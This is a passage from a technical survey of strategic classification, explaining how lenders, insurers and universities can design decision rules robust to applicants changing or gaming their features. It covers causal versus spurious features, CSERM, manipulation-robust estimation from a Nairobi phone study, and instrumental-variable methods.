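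The second experiment is closer to an institution's real problem because Góis and colleagues searched for the best causal rule and the best all-features rule at one agent budget, then tested both at another. When the agents' budget was larger than expected, the causal rules remained optimal, while the rules that used X_s made errors. Causal rules chosen for a budget of at least the max-gap made no errors.

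The theorem guarantees this result for budgets above the max-gap, because the simulated data satisfy all its assumptions. The experiments are more informative about smaller budgets, where the theorem gives no guarantee and the weight on X_s fell gradually. Góis and colleagues found the same patterns in the credit data, whose outcomes they also simulated.

### How much the assumptions demand

The least favourable value of U determines the upper boundary, however rare that value is. If one applicant in ten thousand has debts that he could repay only on an income of 80, the boundary moves from 40 to 80 and the max-gap from 10 to 50. If U is normally distributed and has the same influence at every income, no income guarantees repayment and the max-gap is infinite. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited by assuming that the ambiguous region is bounded and that people can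 leave it with an acceptable effort.

An approximate version of the theorem still holds, though. Suppose people repay when income + W ≥ 40, where W is family support. W is independent of income and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Then 99% of people who earn 47 repay, and 1% of those who earn 33. If the bank sets its threshold at 47 and everyone has a budget of 14, all applicants who earn more than 33 end up at 47 or above. At most about 1% of the people it accepts will default, and at most about 1% of those it refuses would have repaid. Unlike the exact theorem, this argument assumes that the repayment rate at each income is invariant, so it relies on income and W being independent.

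A budget of 14 in this example means people would raise their yearly income by 14,000 to get a loan. Few people could do that, and some of them would choose not to. The assumption is more plausible where the ambiguous region is narrow compared with what people can achieve, as with a language test that applicants can retake after a few months of study.

The budget must also be large enough for every agent in the ambiguous region with a favourable U, not just on average. In the worked example with δ = 0.5, suppose a fifth of the agents, chosen at random, can't change their features. The causal rule then wrongly refuses 2.5% of the population, all of them agents with U = 1. An agent with U = 0 who can't move causes no error, because his outcome stays negative and refusing him is correct. The rule can therefore make no errors even if some people have no chance of acceptance.

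The error-free rule can exist without the assumption that each causal feature has one good direction, but the assumption makes the rule much easier to learn. Attias and colleagues describe a population in which every point between 1/4 and 3/4 is positive except one, b. Agents who start outside this interval can move anywhere, and they break ties against the institution. If the institution accepts b, all of them move to b and fail. A learner with finite data will practically never see b, and its expected error is at least 25% however many examples it has. When the score never falls in the good direction, there can't be an exception like b, because every point above a sure positive is also a sure positive.

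At the other extreme, a very large budget makes the theorem trivially true. In the worked example, 62.5% of agents have a positive outcome before adaptation. With δ = 0.5 this rises to 75%, and the institution rejects the other 25%. Once δ exceeds 1, even an agent who starts at −1 can reach 0. Everyone then has a positive outcome and the institution accepts them all, so its error rate is zero even though its rule no longer distinguishes between agents.

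A driving test works roughly like this, and it's fine if all candidates eventually pass. But a university with a hundred places can't accept a thousand applicants, even if they have all become qualified. It has to raise its threshold until only a hundred can reach it, and each qualified applicant it turns away counts as an error in the model.

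## When spurious features are still worth using

The causal rule in the loan example makes no errors only if everyone who earns between 30 and 40 can raise their income to 40. When some of them can't, the bank makes mistakes that knowing their education would have helped it avoid. The bank may also have aims other than accuracy. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, distinguish three aims: predicting outcomes accurately after people adapt, bringing about the best outcomes, and estimating correctly how much each feature affects the outcome. An insurer setting prices cares mostly about accuracy, while a teacher writing a test may care more about getting students to learn the material.

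### Three aims, three rules

In the model of Shavit and colleagues, the institution gives each agent a score instead of a yes or no, so everyone gains a little by raising it. An agent with features x chooses a vector of actions a, which changes the features and through them the outcome:

$$x' = x + Ma, \qquad y = \omega^{*\top}x' + \text{noise}.$$

Each column of the matrix M lists the effects of one unit of an action on every feature, including those the institution can't see. The vector ω\* holds the true causal effects. If taking action a lowers the agent's utility by ½‖a‖² and the institution's rule has weights ω, the agent's best response is a = MᵀVω, where V removes the hidden features.

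In the paper's example, a car insurer wants to know how safe its customers are. It sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively the customer drives. Only the licence and defensive driving directly affect safety, each with a coefficient of 1. Buying a new car increases customers' defensive driving by 2 units, because they want to protect the car. Learning to ride a motorcycle earns them the licence but makes them more reckless, which reduces their defensive driving by 2 units.

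If the insurer rewards car ownership with a weight of 1, customers buy new cars and their safety rises by 2. But customers who already owned a car get the same discount without becoming safer, so the prices are inaccurate. Minivan ownership is more useful for prediction because many minivan drivers are careful parents, but buying a minivan to get a discount makes nobody safer. The licence is the only visible feature with a causal effect, so the correct coefficients reward only the licence. Customers respond by learning to ride, and their safety falls by 1 because the licence adds 1 and the recklessness takes away 2.

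The rule with the best outcomes has weights proportional to VMMᵀω\*, which here are 2 for car ownership, 0 for the minivan and −1 for the licence. It rewards car ownership, which has no effect of its own, and penalises the licence, which is the only visible cause. This can't happen in the causal graph that Góis and colleagues assume, where raising one's income never changes one's background. Unless an institution is sure its own case is that simple, it can't assume that rewarding a cause will improve the outcome.

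Even if the institution sees every cause, the true coefficients are the best choice for accuracy but not always for outcomes. Shavit and colleagues write that they serve all three aims at once in this case, but the paper's own formula supports a narrower claim. Suppose two visible features have equal effects on the outcome, and a unit of effort raises the first by 2 and the second by 1. Among rules with weight vectors of the same length, the one with the best outcomes puts four times as much weight on the first feature, because effort raises it more.

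The insurer can find the outcome-maximising weights without knowing M or the hidden features. It applies no rule to one group of customers, rewards a different visible feature in each of d other groups, and compares the average outcomes. All d + 1 groups can run at the same time. The insurer's prices will be less accurate during the experiment, and the method is practical only if outcomes arrive soon after decisions.

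Shavit and colleagues split a rule's squared error, apart from a constant, into its error on the original population and its error in predicting how adaptation changes the outcome. This split requires that people's changes be uncorrelated with their starting features. A spurious feature usually lowers the first error and raises the second, but the second counts only in proportion to the share of people who respond to the rule. Using the feature is therefore likely to reduce the total error if few people respond. If many do, the institution needs some way to predict how their changes will affect outcomes.

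### CSERM, step by step

Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed an algorithm for this called CSERM. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the standard practice of choosing the model with the smallest loss on the data. The algorithm starts with data from before anyone adapted, and the institution must specify which features are causal. Then, in each of several rounds, the institution publishes a rule and collects data from people who have responded to it.

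**A model of how outcomes change.** The algorithm first fits a model h(x_c, x_s) that predicts the outcome from the unadapted features. For an agent who would move under a proposed rule, it applies h to his new causal features and his old spurious ones, as explained earlier. For an agent who would stay, it keeps the recorded outcome y. The updated outcome is

$$\tilde y = y + \mu\,\big(h(x_c', x_s) - y\big),$$

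where μ is close to 1 for agents who move and close to 0 for the rest. It changes smoothly between the two, so that gradient methods can work with it.

**The strategic hinge loss.** With labels of 1 and −1, the ordinary hinge loss of a score s is max{0, 1 − ys}. The strategic version adds the most that an agent could gain by moving. If the cost is straight-line distance and acceptance is worth 2, an agent can raise his score by at most 2‖w‖, where w is the rule's weights, and the loss becomes

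$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(s + 2\lVert w\rVert)\}.$$

For a rule with ‖w‖ = 1, a bad borrower adds nothing to the loss only if his starting score is −3 or lower, compared with −1 under the ordinary hinge. A good borrower adds nothing from −1 upwards, because he can raise his score enough to reach the margin. By itself, this loss leads to stricter rules that keep bad borrowers out. But if h predicts that a bad borrower will repay after raising his income, CSERM treats him as a good one, and accepting him no longer counts as a mistake.

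**Reconstructing the original X_s.** After the first round, the institution has data on people who have adapted, and this data covers incomes that were rare before. But it records their new education, while h takes their original education as input. CSERM works backwards from an agent's present position to the points the agent could have started from, which form a line segment when the rule is linear. It then averages the original X_s along that segment, giving more weight to points that were more common in the unadapted data.

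For example, suppose an agent now has an income of 10 and an education of 6, and could have started anywhere on the line segment between that point and an income of 8 and an education of 4. If all starting points are equally likely, the estimate of his original education is 5. If the lower half of the segment originally held three times as many people as the upper half, spread evenly within each half, the estimate is 4.75. The algorithm then adds the features (10, 4.75) and his outcome to the training data for h.

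New data help only if people move to places where h is uncertain, and the rule determines where they move. To encourage exploration, CSERM can therefore add a penalty to its objective that grows when people's new causal features and old spurious ones form combinations already common in the data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld multiply the penalty's weight by 0.4 each round, so after five rounds it is about a hundredth of its initial value.

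In a synthetic example where no straight line separates positive from negative cases, ordinary training and CSERM without exploration both failed. With exploration, CSERM learned a rule that led one cluster of negative cases to move to where the outcome is positive, and it reached 100% accuracy.

### Results on card fraud and spam

Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested CSERM on two real datasets, one of credit card transactions and one of social network users, some of whom are spammers. Only the feature values in these tests are real. The researchers chose some features to be causal, hid others to serve as U, and built X_s by mixing a few of the hidden ones. They fitted a model to the real labels and used its predictions as the true outcomes, which let them compute an outcome for any change of features. They also simulated the responses.

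The card data has 6 causal features and 16 hidden ones, all anonymised combinations of the original measurements, so the label "causal" has no meaning outside the simulation. The data had only 492 frauds, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld generated more to balance the classes. Each run used 3,000 training cases. Methods that learn over time got 1,000 unadapted cases at the start and 200 adapted ones in each of ten rounds, while the others got 3,000 unadapted cases. The researchers set the cost of moving so that about half the cases would move in the first round, and they averaged the results over 15 random splits of the data.

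| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| CSERM with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| CSERM without exploration | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Anticipates movement, treats outcomes as fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Retraining on all past data, all features | 71.6% | 78.7% |
| Retraining on all past data, causal features only | 63.6% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary training | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training if nobody adapts | 77.5% | 91.2% |

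On card fraud, CSERM was about ten points more accurate than ordinary training would have been in a population that never adapted, because it led people to change their outcomes. With exploration, 13.8% of cases went from negative to positive and 1.7% went the other way. It is hard to picture a fraudulent transaction becoming genuine, but the same arithmetic could apply to borrowers. The gain in accuracy came with lower average welfare for the people being classified.

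CSERM's advantage on card fraud depends on how easily people can change their features. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld halved the cost of changing them, CSERM's accuracy rose to 91.5% and ordinary training's fell to 61.4%. At four times the original cost, CSERM reached 79.1%, only 1.6 points ahead of the method that treats outcomes as fixed.

The causal-only baseline retrains in each round on all past data, adapted and unadapted, but excludes the spurious features, X_s. The fairest comparison is with the method that retrains in the same way on all features. Relative to that method, excluding X_s lowered accuracy by eight points on card fraud and made no clear difference on spam. On card fraud, causal-only retraining was also less accurate than ordinary training that did not account for adaptation.

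This doesn't show that the best causal rule would have lost. The baseline doesn't anticipate movement, and an ordinarily trained classifier sets its threshold near the point where positive outcomes become more likely than negative ones. People who adapt move only as far as that threshold, so roughly half of them may well have a negative outcome. The error-free rule of Góis and colleagues instead puts the threshold at the safe end of the ambiguous region. Horowitz and Rosenfeld didn't test a causal-only rule that anticipates movement, so it's unclear how much of the eight points better thresholds could have recovered.

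### Causal features beyond the training data

The spam experiment includes a trap. One causal feature raises the outcome score up to a certain value and lowers it beyond that. More precisely, if g is the original linear score, γ the turning point and x_i the feature, the score beyond γ is

$$g(x) - \beta\,(x_i - \gamma).$$

Horowitz and Rosenfeld chose γ and β so that the change reversed the outcomes of only about 5% of the original cases. The feature therefore nearly always helps in the original data, and a model trained on that data gives it a positive weight. People then raise the feature past the turning point. A bank could face a similar problem with working hours, which increase a borrower's income until he falls ill from overwork.

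Even when P(Y|X_c) is invariant, the institution can still be wrong about it at values of X_c it has rarely seen. The method that anticipates movement but treats outcomes as fixed turned 7.2% of the spam cases from positive to negative. Causal-only retraining turned 1.1% from positive to negative and 0.2% from negative to positive. CSERM with exploration turned 0.1% from positive to negative.

CSERM avoids the trap by learning from people who have moved. Its accuracy on spam improved by about six points between the first and last rounds. At a real institution, some applicants would have to pass the turning point, and suffer for it, before the rule improved.

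In another synthetic experiment by Horowitz and Rosenfeld, the best rule does not use the causal feature. The outcome is positive only inside a circle. All the positive cases start inside it, and the negative cases start far below it. A method that treats outcomes as fixed sets a strict threshold that only the positive cases can reach. But meeting the threshold requires them to raise their causal feature, which moves them out of the circle and turns their outcomes negative. As a result, the method is only 50% accurate.

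A strict threshold on X_s alone works much better, because the positive cases can meet it by changing a feature that doesn't affect their outcome. CSERM found this solution after several rounds. So when raising a causal feature might do harm, an institution may do better to reward a feature that people can change without affecting their outcome, as long as the people it wants to refuse can't change it enough to qualify.

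### Weighting features by how costly they are to fake

CSERM needs to know which features are causal, though its accuracy declines only gradually as more of them are misidentified. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, instead use the cost of manipulating each feature. They object that restricting a rule to causal or otherwise theoretically justified features in effect assumes that those features are impossible to manipulate and that the rest can be manipulated at no cost, when most behaviour can be manipulated at some cost.

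In their model, a person whose natural behaviour is x_i⁰ pays a quadratic cost for departing from it, described by a matrix C_i. Facing a linear rule with weights β, he changes his behaviour to x_i⁰ + C_i⁻¹β. The estimator chooses the weights that fit best after this response:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[y_i - \beta_0 - \beta^\top\big(x_i^0 + C_i^{-1}\beta\big)\Big]^2.$$

If behaviour is very hard to change, C_i⁻¹ is close to zero and the method becomes ordinary least squares. The method gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. Because the outcome y_i stays fixed, nobody has to sort the features into causes and non-causes.

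Björkegren and colleagues point out that manipulation does no damage to prediction if everyone is equally good at it, because everyone's score then rises by the same amount and the intercept β₀ can absorb the increase. The damage comes from differences between people. The earlier linear example, where Y = X_c + U and X_s = U + N, shows how much these matter. Suppose that raising X_s by Δ costs Δ²/20, so an agent who faces a weight of b on X_s raises it by 10b, and suppose that only half the agents respond. With a weight of 1 on X_c and the best intercept, the mean squared error is

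$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + 25b^4.$$

The weight that was best before adaptation, b = 0.5, gives an error of 2.06, while ignoring X_s gives an error of 1. The best weight is now about 0.22, with an error of 0.72. If everyone had responded, the last term would disappear and 0.5 would still be the best weight, with an error of 0.5.

Manipulation can even help prediction if people with better outcomes find it easier. A bank could then learn something from an applicant having managed to get a diploma.

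Retraining can reach a rule similar to the robust estimator's, but slowly. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, least squares had a squared error of 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 with it, while the robust estimator's error under manipulation was 1.94. Repeated retraining on all past data reduced the error to 1.96, but only after a thousand rules had been published. Retraining on only the latest data never converged.

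### The Kenyan experiment

To test the method on people, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that lend money in Kenya based on phone records. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead predicted characteristics such as income or intelligence and paid people according to the prediction.

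The experiment first measured how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. In some weeks participants got no incentive, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent that week. For each US cent of incentive, participants sent about 25 more texts a week but called only about 0.5 more people during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

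In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly varied whether the payment followed a standard rule or a robust one, and whether participants saw the formula. Participants who saw it got an explanation in plain words and sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Disclosing the formula reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for the standard rules and by about 8% for the robust ones.

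*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, applies the adjustment to a rule for income. The standard rule paid 0.66 shillings for each call made and deducted about half a shilling for each text sent. The robust rule still paid 0.53 per call but deducted only 0.10 per text, plus another 0.12 if the text was sent in the evening. It kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder to manipulate, even though making a call doesn't raise anyone's income.

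This is better evidence than a simulation because real people with incentives decided how to respond. But it covers only gaming, since sending fewer texts for a week doesn't change a person's income or intelligence. The signals were also weak. In the 2020 version, three phone behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, compared with about 62% for overall phone activity. An institution with better predictors would have more to lose from gaming, and possibly more to gain from the adjustment.

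### One attempt and unknown costs

Measuring costs took months of trial payments, which many institutions couldn't arrange. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider an institution that must choose its rule once, before seeing any response. Financial regulators and schools that can't experiment on their pupils may be in this position. A slightly wrong guess about costs can ruin accuracy in the worst case, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld minimise the largest loss over a set of plausible costs.

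In the earlier population, for example, scores run from 0 to 10 and the good borrowers are those who start at 5 or above. If the bank knows only that people can raise their scores by between 1 and 3 points, its best threshold is 7, with an error of at most 10%. A threshold of 6 would risk an error of 20% if people can move 3 points, and so would a threshold of 8 if they can move only 1. Larger moves increase the error when they let bad borrowers near the threshold pass, and reduce it when they let good ones pass.

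With several features, the effect of a cost function on a linear rule comes down to one number, the most by which a unit of budget can raise the score. This number is a dual norm of the weights β:

$$\lVert\beta\rVert_{*} = \sup_{\text{cost of } v \,=\, 1} \beta^\top v.$$

Suppose a rule gives income and education a weight of 1 each, one unit of effort raises either income by 1 unit or education by 4, and effort spent on the two combines like straight-line distance. An agent can raise his score by up to √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, per unit of effort. Halving the weight on education reduces this to √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use this maximum gain in the strategic hinge loss in place of the ordinary length of the weight vector, and add a penalty based on it to make the problem tractable. The gap between their algorithms' result and the best worst-case value of this objective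 shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of computation steps.

Like the Kenyan estimator, this method assumes that outcomes don't change. It would therefore give income less weight because it is easy to raise, even if everyone who raised it became a better borrower. That assumption can reduce accuracy. In the card fraud simulation, the method that treated outcomes as fixed was about nine points less accurate than CSERM.

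The institution also has to decide how wide a range of costs to guard against. Björkegren and colleagues asked people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to incentives. The answers implied that making calls was about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as sending texts, but the ratio measured in their experiment was about 14. They used their fitted model of behaviour to predict errors under a disclosed formula. In these predictions, a robust rule for income built on the survey costs still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs would have given, but the equivalent rule for intelligence achieved none.

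## Finding out which features are causal

Measuring how hard it is for people to change a feature doesn't show whether the change makes them better borrowers. Góis and colleagues assume that the institution can already tell causal features from spurious ones, and CSERM needs the same knowledge as an input, but a bank's past records rarely contain it.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case in which two features are equal for everyone in the past data, and only the first affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. Any rule with weight α on the first feature and 1 − α on the second therefore fits that data perfectly. If people then raise only the second feature, by Δ, the rule's prediction is too high by (1 − α)Δ. Only α = 1 avoids this error, and it can't be identified from the past data, however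 much there is.

### Why incentive design needs causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues proved that clever rule design can't make up for not knowing which features are causal. They define a "good incentives problem", in which a solver receives the joint distribution of features and outcome, together with the cost of every change to the features. It must return a rule that raises the average outcome, or report that no such rule exists. Anyone who could always solve this problem could also find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which pairs of variables are connected, with one call to the solver per arrow.

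Take their example of open-source contributions and engineering skill, and suppose we know that one causes the other but not which. The proof sets the solver a specially built problem:

1. Skill is the outcome, and contributions are a feature that people can change for free.
2. A second feature is a copy of each person's original contributions. Changing the copy, or anything else, costs more than acceptance is worth.
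3. The solver looks for a rule that raises average skill.

If contributions cause skill, such a rule exists. It accepts people whose contributions equal whatever level would raise their skill, given their original features. (The rule reads original contributions from the copy because people overwrite them when they respond.) Complying is free, so everyone does it, average skill rises, and the solver has to return a rule. If skill causes contributions instead, changing contributions doesn't affect skill and the solver has to report failure, so its answer shows which one causes the other.

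The proof assumes that for each arrow from V to W, some change in V raises the average of W. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails, for example, when Y = εX, where ε has mean zero and is independent of X. X then affects the spread of Y but not its average, so no rule can raise the average, and the solver reports failure even though the arrow exists.

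Some earlier work avoids the question by assuming a convenient cost function, under which a change costs more the more it improves the outcome, and nothing if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data is also a causal inference problem. In a linear model with n causal features and m others, someone who had the function could look up the cost of a small increase and a small decrease in each feature. From these 2(n + m) costs, they could work out which features are causal and whether each of those raises or lowers the outcome.

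Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se". Passive data often can't settle the direction of a causal arrow, but experiments and prior knowledge can. The theorem also applies to a solver that works for any outcome and costs. A bank has one outcome and one set of costs, so it needs much less than the whole causal graph, and it might even find a good rule by luck. Finally, the theorem is about improving outcomes. An institution that only wants accurate predictions can sometimes get them without working out which features are causal, as the phone experiment in Nairobi showed for behaviour that didn't affect the outcome.

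### Comparing environments

The necessary variation may already exist in the records if they come from different places or periods. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses data from several environments, such as different experimental settings, and keeps every model that predicts equally well in all of them. Under the paper's assumptions, these models include the causal one with high probability, so a feature that appears in all of them is very likely a cause. The method also gives confidence intervals for the size of each effect.

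For example, suppose applicants earn either 35 or 45, and again repay when income + 10U ≥ 40. Half have family wealth (U = 1), independently of income. Half are graduates. 80% of graduates have family wealth, compared with 20% of non-graduates. In the bank's first cohort, half the applicants earn 35. In the second, either only 20% earn 35, or incomes are the same but a free course has given everyone a diploma. The table compares repayment rates in the first and second cohorts.

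| Features in the model | Second cohort earns more | Second cohort has more diplomas |
|---|---|---|
| None | All: 75%, 90% (reject) | All: 75%, 75% (keep) |
| Education | Graduates: 90%, 96% (reject) | Graduates: 90%, 75% (reject) |
| Income | Earning 35: 50%, 50% (keep) | Earning 35: 50%, 50% (keep) |
| Both | Graduates earning 35: 80%, 80% (keep) | Graduates earning 35: 80%, 50% (reject) |

When the second cohort earns more, both surviving models contain income, so the bank can conclude that income is a cause. But one of them also uses education, and it predicts better. A bank that chose the more accurate model would keep rewarding diplomas and would be vulnerable once people started buying them. When the second cohort has more diplomas, the bank learns that education is unreliable, but the empty model also survives. The surviving models then have no feature in common, so the method can't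 identify any cause. When the bank uses all three cohorts together, only the income model survives.

So a bank needs past variation both in the causes, to identify them, and in the spurious features, to rule them out. The way the outcome depends on its causes must also stay the same. A recession that wiped out family savings between the two cohorts would lead the bank to reject the income model as well. Small samples cause a milder problem. The tests then reject too few models, and the surviving models are likely to share fewer features.

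### Learning from how people respond

An institution's own rule also creates variation. In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, the institution publishes a linear score, and each person spends a fixed budget on whichever feature raises the score most per unit spent. From time to time, the institution refits the score by least squares to all the data so far, including the adapted data.

In their example, a university notices that applicants whose parents arrive in expensive cars do well in their studies. If it rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit. The link between cars and success then weakens in the data, so the next fitted model gives cars less weight. If the university rewards school grades and applicants study harder, their later success confirms the weight on grades.

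Bechavod and colleagues prove that this retraining recovers the effects of the features that people have changed, and that the estimates improve the more often people change them. It gives no reliable estimate for a feature that nobody has changed, and it may never lead anyone to change that feature. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂, everyone starts at zero on both features, and each person can raise one of them by 1. If the first rule favours x₁, everyone raises x₁ and has an outcome of 1. Any weight on x₂ fits these data. A common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which here are 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. The next group therefore also raises x₁, as does every group after it, and the institution never discovers that x₂ has twice the effect.

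Their remedy is to break ties the other way. Among the rules that fit equally well, the institution picks one with a large weight in a direction the data don't yet cover, which induces people to change something new. With d features, people will have changed all of them after at most d rounds of refitting. In some of those rounds, though, people put their effort into a feature the institution knows nothing about.

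The method fails if people falsify their records, because a forged exam result doesn't affect later success, even if real mastery of the subject would. It also assumes that each person's remaining noise has mean zero whatever their original features are. The loan example violates this, since a diploma is evidence of family wealth. In the linear model used earlier, Y = X_c + U and X_s = U + N, where X_c, U and N are independent with variance 1. Suppose half the applicants face a rule that ignores X_s, and the other half face one that leads each to raise X_s by 1. Least squares on the pooled data gives X_s a coefficient of 0.44, although its true effect is zero. Without adaptation the coefficient would be 0.5, so these responses remove only a small part of the bias.

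### The published rule as an instrument

The same data contain the right answer. The second rule raised the average of X_s by 1 and the average of Y by 0, so the effect of X_s is 0/1 = 0. Least squares gives a different answer because it mostly compares people with each other, and people with a high X_s tend to have a high U. Comparing the two groups' averages uses only the differences that the rule created. A variable that allows such a comparison is called an instrument. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* that published rules can serve as instruments.

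An instrument must affect the features, affect the outcome only through those features, and be independent of people's hidden circumstances. Published rules affect the features because people respond to the rules. To make the rules independent of hidden circumstances, the institution can choose them at random, or at least without regard to who is applying.

With several features, one comparison isn't enough. Suppose a university tries three admission formulas on similar groups of applicants and later records the average college grade of each group.

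| Formula | SAT score | School grade | College grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.50 |
| Second | 1,100 | 3.1 | 2.55 |
| Third | 1,020 | 3.4 | 2.70 |

Someone who looked only at SAT scores under the first two formulas would conclude that 100 points add 0.05 to the college grade. But school grades rose as well. If s is the effect of one SAT point and g the effect of one school grade point, then

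$$100s + 0.1g = 0.05, \qquad 20s + 0.4g = 0.20.$$

The solution is s = 0 and g = 0.5, so all of the improvement came from school grades. The university had to change its formula twice because it had two unknown effects to estimate.

Harris and colleagues do this for any number of rules and features by two-stage least squares. They estimate how the average features change with the weights in the rule, and how the average outcome changes with the weights. They then use both estimates to solve for the effect of each feature on the outcome. The second estimate alone gives the direction in which to move the weights to improve average outcomes.

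If an institution adds random variation to its weights, the error of the estimated effects shrinks in proportion to 1/(σ²√T), where σ² is the variance of each weight and T is the number of applicants. Halving the variance therefore quadruples the number of applicants needed for the same accuracy. Smaller differences between the formulas may seem fairer to applicants, but they require more applicants to take part in the experiment.

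Harris and colleagues tested the method on data modelled on real records of SAT scores, school grades and college grades. They assumed that SAT scores had no effect on college grades and that each school grade point raised college grades by 0.5 points. They also gave disadvantaged applicants lower starting scores and grades, and made it harder for them to improve. Over 5,000 rounds, the instrument-based estimates converged on the true effects. The ordinary least squares estimate for the SAT stayed at about 0.05 college grade points per 100 SAT points, even as more data came in.

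This doesn't contradict the theorem about incentive design, because publishing different rules is an experiment on the applicants. The method depends on the second condition, which fails in Shavit and colleagues' car insurance example, where the rule also affects safety through driving habits the insurer can't see. The third condition can fail even with random formulas if applicants wait for a formula that suits them. The method also assumes linear effects and linear scores, which poorly describe applicants who stop as soon as they reach a bank's threshold.

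### When only accepted applicants have outcomes

The university example included college grades for every applicant. A real university sees grades only for the students it admits, just as a bank sees repayment only for the loans it makes. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that this selection invalidates the instrument, because a new rule also changes who gets in.

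Suppose students from advantaged homes get college grades 0.2 points higher than others with the same school record. Under one formula, half the admitted students are advantaged. Another formula puts more weight on the SAT, and 70% of those it admits are advantaged. This difference alone raises the average college grade of admitted students by 0.04 points. If their average SAT score is 80 points higher under the second formula, the instrument again gives an estimated effect of 0.05 grade points per 100 SAT points, even if the SAT has no effect on grades.

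Vo and colleagues propose comparing only formulas whose weights are proportional, such as 1 and 3 in one year and 2 and 6 in another. Doubling all the weights doubles everyone's effort. If the same effort produces the same improvement for everyone, the ranking of applicants doesn't change. A university that admits by rank then takes in the same mix of backgrounds in both years, so any change in average college grades must come from the changed features. Each pair of proportional formulas gives one equation like the two above, so the university needs at least as many different pairs as it has features.

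A lender could copy this only if it accepted a fixed share of its applicants, because with a fixed threshold, doubling the weights would change who passes. The assumption that effort works equally well for everyone is also strong. It fails in Harris and colleagues' data, where disadvantaged applicants had to work harder for the same improvement.

Causal features are even harder to find when there are other institutions, because applicants also respond to their formulas and can enrol in only one place. Vo and colleagues therefore propose a protocol in which all institutions scale their formulas in the same rounds. In a simulation with three colleges, two followed the protocol while the third changed its formula on its own schedule. When the third joined, all three colleges' estimates became more accurate. Competing banks might not agree to such a protocol so easily, and Vo and colleagues see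 a role for a regulator.

An institution that has learned the true effects may still not want to use them as its weights. In the model of Vo and colleagues, the rule that maximises the outcomes of those admitted balances selecting people who are already strong against motivating people to improve. In their simulation with one college, this rule did only slightly better than the true causal weights, with an average outcome of 2.530 compared with 2.511.

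### Finding out who is gaming

All these methods concern what happens when a feature really changes, but people can also falsify a causal feature. A forged payslip doesn't help someone repay a loan the way a higher income does, so a causal classifier has no protection against forgery. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) uses causal inference to look for the people or companies most likely to falsify their data.

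Their main example is American health insurance. The government pays private insurers according to the diagnoses they report for their members, which rewards them for reporting illnesses that members don't have. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. In their model, an insurer weighs the extra payment against λ times the cost of exaggerating, where λ represents the insurer's reluctance to game. The government wants to audit the insurers with the lowest λ, but it can't compute λ without knowing how ill the members really are.

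In one of the paper's examples, one insurer reports that 10% of its members have a certain illness, when only 5% do. A second insurer reports about 14%, when 12% do. Ranking insurers by what they report would send auditors to the second, although the first exaggerates far more. Chang and colleagues instead ask what each insurer would have reported for the same members. In their model, the second insurer would have reported about 6.7% for the first one's members, while the first reported 10%. They prove that such comparisons rank insurers correctly by λ, even though λ remains unknown.

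The method estimates what another insurer would have reported by comparing members of different insurers who have the same recorded characteristics. This works only if the records capture every relevant difference in health and each insurer has some members of every type. The method also counts any remaining difference in reporting as gaming, so an insurer that is better at diagnosing illness would appear to be gaming.

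On simulated data with 20 agents whose populations differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best causal method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard anomaly detector. This causal method had no advantage when the populations didn't differ.

The test on real data is much weaker. Claims data from private insurers are hard to get, so Chang and colleagues used a sample of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public scheme for Americans aged 65 and over, and treated each state as one agent. They ranked the states by how readily diabetes was diagnosed, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved the share of for-profit providers, as one would expect if profit encourages gaming. But only one of the five was statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 104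 statistics, chance alone would produce about five significant correlations, positive or negative.

### The price of sorting features wrongly

Some recent theory still assumes that the causal graph is known. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), agents can be unsure about the classifier and the strength of each causal effect, but everyone knows which arrows the graph contains. In practice, an institution will probably misjudge whether some of its features are causal, so it matters how much harm these mistakes do.

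Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this by giving CSERM a deliberately wrong list. They picked features at random, listed the causal ones as non-causal and vice versa, and gradually increased the number of mistakes. Accuracy fell slowly. On card fraud, every feature had to be in the wrong group before accuracy dropped to the level of the method that treats outcomes as fixed. On spam, it stayed above that level even then. When they removed the same features from the data instead, accuracy fell quickly and sharply.

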